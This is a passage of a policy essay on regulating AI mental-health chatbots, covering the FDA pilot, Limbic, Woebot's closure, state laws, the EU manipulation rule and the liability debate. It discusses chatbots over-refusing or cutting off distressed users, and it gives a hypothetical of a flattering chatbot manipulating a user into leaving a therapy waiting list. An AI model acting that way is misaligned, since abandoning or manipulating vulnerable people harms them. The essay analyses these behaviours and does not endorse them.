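The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but the law firm Steptoe noted in July 2026 that none was for mental health. The FDA has instead let two mental health companies into a pilot scheme called TEMPO, which lets companies offer a device to certain Medicare patients before the FDA authorises it, while they collect data on how those patients do. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether the devices in the scheme work for these uses.

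One of the two companies is Limbic, based in London. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes its service, Unpacked, in which an AI voice delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Patients don't need a smartphone, and Limbic waives their share of the cost, so the service could reach people who have trouble getting other care.

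The pilot won't reach the people at highest risk. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders and eating disorders among the reasons to exclude a patient. The other company, SonderMind, offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that it excludes people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions make the pilot safer, but many of the excluded people will still have a general-purpose chatbot on their phones.

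Innolitics also describes the best public evidence for Limbic's system, a study of 227 people with concerns such as low mood. Each person had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety system. Clinicians who didn't know which was which gave Limbic's sessions an average of 4.5 for therapeutic skill and the ordinary models' 3.2. Limbic's system also outscored the human therapists. But the ratings don't show whether anyone got better, and no group went without a session.

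Limbic's detector for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or a danger to others had an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines the share of risky messages the detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. If the two shares were equal, it would miss 31% of risky messages, so the clinicians' involvement matters.

The FDA says it hasn't evaluated effectiveness, so Innolitics is right only in a weak sense when it takes Limbic's place in the pilot to mean that the agency found enough clinical evidence to let the device onto the market.

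The FDA is also thinking about its rules for all devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics, the agency's 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA states on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance and doesn't propose a policy. The agency took comments until 19 October 2026.

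The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also starts from what a manufacturer intends a product to do. Great Britain's rules require a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, but don't specify what the patient would otherwise have had. Manufacturers can certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, while an independent body must assess devices in Class IIa and above. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first company to get a mental health AI product certified in Class IIa. British patients can therefore use an independently assessed AI product for mental health, while American patients have only the pilot.

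### Why Woebot closed and ChatGPT did not

The chatbot Woebot guided people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It began on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and its developer closed the app on 30 June 2025. Aguilar (2025) reported in a newsletter for the health news site STAT that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She said this had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI.

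This is the founder's own explanation, and the FDA didn't order the app to close. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) describes the app as a nonprescription tool, and the company had offered it for eight years. Authorisation would have let the company market Woebot as a treatment, which matters for getting insurers to pay. An official told the FDA's advisers that insurers currently favour digital treatments the FDA has cleared.

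General-purpose chatbots avoid this cost because American law defines a medical device by what its maker intends it to do. Software qualifies if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A company therefore needs evidence if it says its chatbot treats depression, but generally not if it offers the chatbot for general use, even if a million people a week tell it about suicidal thoughts. The chair of the November meeting said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available chatbots.

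The definition does give the FDA some room to act, because a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can show what its maker intends. A company that trained its chatbot to deliver a course of therapy and advertised it to depressed people might not escape regulation with a disclaimer in its terms of service that the chatbot isn't a therapist.

The gap has mixed effects on users with no other help. They can use a capable chatbot now for little or no money, which they probably couldn't if every general-purpose chatbot needed authorisation before it could discuss sadness. But the gap also gives developers less reason to build and test a product for these users. When a specialised product closes, some of its users will move to a general-purpose chatbot, as many of Ash's did.

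Such products also close for reasons other than regulation. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood closed his app, Yara AI, because he decided it was too dangerous.

### State laws

State legislators have moved faster than the FDA. The table lists two laws and one bill, and its last column is a prediction.

| Measure | What it requires | What it compares the chatbot with | Likely effect on a user with no other help |
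|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy (August 2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients | A licensed therapist | Loses therapy apps but keeps general-purpose chatbots |
| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm that includes crisis referrals | Nothing | Gets a referral, with or without a conversation |
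| A New York bill | Chatbots may not hold discussions suited to licensed professionals | A licensed professional | Could lose both therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots |

Illinois's law protects people from software that poses as a therapist, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts peer support and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. But a company can comply by removing the word "therapy" from its advertising without making its chatbot any safer. A company that has tested its product as a treatment, and wants to say so, can't offer it unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. In a Fortune (2025) report, app developers, policymakers and mental health advocates all called the patchwork of state laws inadequate to protect users.

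The ban would make sense for Joan if it led her to a therapist. But it doesn't shorten her wait, and it treats her the same as someone who could see a therapist next week.

California's law leaves companies more freedom. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, which arguably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The operator must publish its protocol and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has required operators of AI companions to make similar referrals since November 2025.

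A chatbot can comply with the California law by giving Joan a number, whether it then keeps talking to her or ends the conversation. Those two responses could affect her very differently. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws also don't specify what a chatbot should do when a user turns down the referral.

The New York bill would go much further, at least according to Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. Techdirt is a technology policy site that strongly opposes such laws. A psychologist might reasonably discuss almost anything that upsets a person, including a payroll mistake, so a broad reading of the bill could stop a chatbot from having most of its useful conversations with Joan.

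### The European Union's rule on manipulation

The EU's AI Act includes an explicitly counterfactual test. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if this leads them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Tappin notes that a company can break the rule without intending to, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor the official guidelines specify what "otherwise" means.

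Suppose a flattering chatbot tells Joan that she understands herself better than any therapist could, and she gives up her place on the waiting list. Whether she would "otherwise" have kept it depends on the comparison:

- With no chatbot, she would have kept her place.
- With a less flattering version of the same chatbot, she would also have kept it.
- With a competitor's chatbot that flatters people just as much, she would have given it up anyway.

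The third comparison would let companies excuse each other's manipulation, so a court should be reluctant to use it. The second fits the wording best, because the rule is about a technique that impairs a person's judgement, and the natural alternative is the same conversation without that technique. On that reading, a company couldn't defend itself by showing that its users had no therapist. In mid-2026, Tappin was still waiting for the first major enforcement cases.

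The rule is unlikely to affect a plain refusal, which may leave somebody alone but doesn't manipulate them.

### The dispute over liability

Critics of the new laws think liability will push companies to have their chatbots decline to help users in distress. Techdirt sets out an argument by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh that companies can't predict which conversations somebody will later link to a death, so they will protect themselves by having chatbots recite a hotline number at any sign of distress, or end the conversation. Miers and Yeh expect some users to feel ashamed or frustrated, and others to move to services with fewer safeguards.

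Suppose the company behind the imaginary chatbot that causes 100 deaths a year and prevents 300 had to pay $5 million in damages for each death it causes. The company would save $500 million a year by declining to engage, although 200 more people would die each year. The relatives of the 300 people whom the chatbot would have saved usually have no claim, because American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger.

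This calculation leaves out the money companies earn from people who keep talking, which gives them a reason to engage. It also leaves out the limits on liability. American courts don't normally make a company pay for every death connected with its product. In many states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so the court would compare the chatbot with a safer chatbot. A company that had already taken every reasonable precaution would have a good defence, if it could afford to present it.

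The law may also treat stopping help differently from never starting it. Someone who starts to help a person in danger can be liable for stopping in a way that leaves that person worse off. If courts applied this rule to chatbots, a company that abruptly cut Joan off after a year of nightly conversations might be liable, while a company that turned her away at her first message would not be.

Techdirt argues for a liability shield for companies that try to help people in distress, modeled on Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. As evidence of benefit, it cites a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, in which 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide. We should take those reports seriously, but the survey had no comparison group and could not have included anyone who had died.

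A broad shield would also remove much of the financial reason to prevent the 100 deaths. Techdirt says that Miers and Yeh don't want to abolish accountability, and that a shield could exist alongside rules against chatbots posing as licensed professionals. But those rules wouldn't stop a chatbot that is honest about being an AI from helping someone write a suicide note.

Defenders of liability argue that companies have neglected dangers they knew about. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and weakened its safeguards against self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI has contested the suit.

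A lawsuit can also accuse a company of misleading the public about its product's safety. Such a claim depends on whether the product matches what the company said about it. If a company misled parents about its chatbot's safety, their children's lack of a therapist would be no defence. These claims also put less pressure on companies to decline to offer help, because a company can avoid them by describing its product honestly.

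A narrower shield might partly satisfy both sides. It could protect a company that tests its chatbot in long conversations, lets outsiders check the results and fixes serious faults promptly, but not one that ignores a known fault. Chatbots that abandon people in distress would have to score worse on the tests, or the shield would reward refusals. Government approval alone shouldn't be enough to qualify. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies might use an authorisation to protect themselves from people their products had harmed.

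### Whether replies have changed

The evidence so far mostly suggests that chatbots have become slower to refuse and less insistent about hotlines as laws and lawsuits have accumulated, which is the opposite of how critics say companies respond. In late 2024, ChatGPT often avoided even low-risk questions about suicide. By September 2026, after California's law had taken effect, most of the chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues gave a referral and kept talking, and newer versions pushed outside help less than older ones. After a user had declined help, all but the three most persistent chatbots each offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies.

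Liability could still have an effect. Nepal and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces, and a company worried about lawsuits might add its filters to the public app instead. Small companies are less able to afford a lawsuit, so their chatbots might also refuse more often than the large developers' models in the study.

Some evidence also supports the defenders. OpenAI published its account of failures in long conversations in August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and announced a large reduction in bad replies two months later. The lawsuit may have sped up these steps, but OpenAI was also facing heavy press coverage and had been working with clinicians.

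Researchers could get better evidence by testing public apps in California and in a state without such a law, before and after the law takes effect:

effect of the law = (change in California) − (change in the other state)

If refusals rose from 5% to 12% of test conversations in California and from 5% to 8% elsewhere, the law's estimated effect would be 4 percentage points. But companies often use the same policy everywhere, in which case this comparison would show no effect even if the law had changed replies across the whole country.

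Starting in July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to file yearly reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Operators must report how many crisis referrals their chatbots gave, but need not say how many users contacted anyone. They must also describe their measures to stop chatbots from responding about suicidal thoughts, which a cautious lawyer could easily read as a reason for chatbots to refuse to discuss them. The state could correct this by also asking how often a chatbot ended a conversation after someone mentioned suicide, and what a sample of those users did next.
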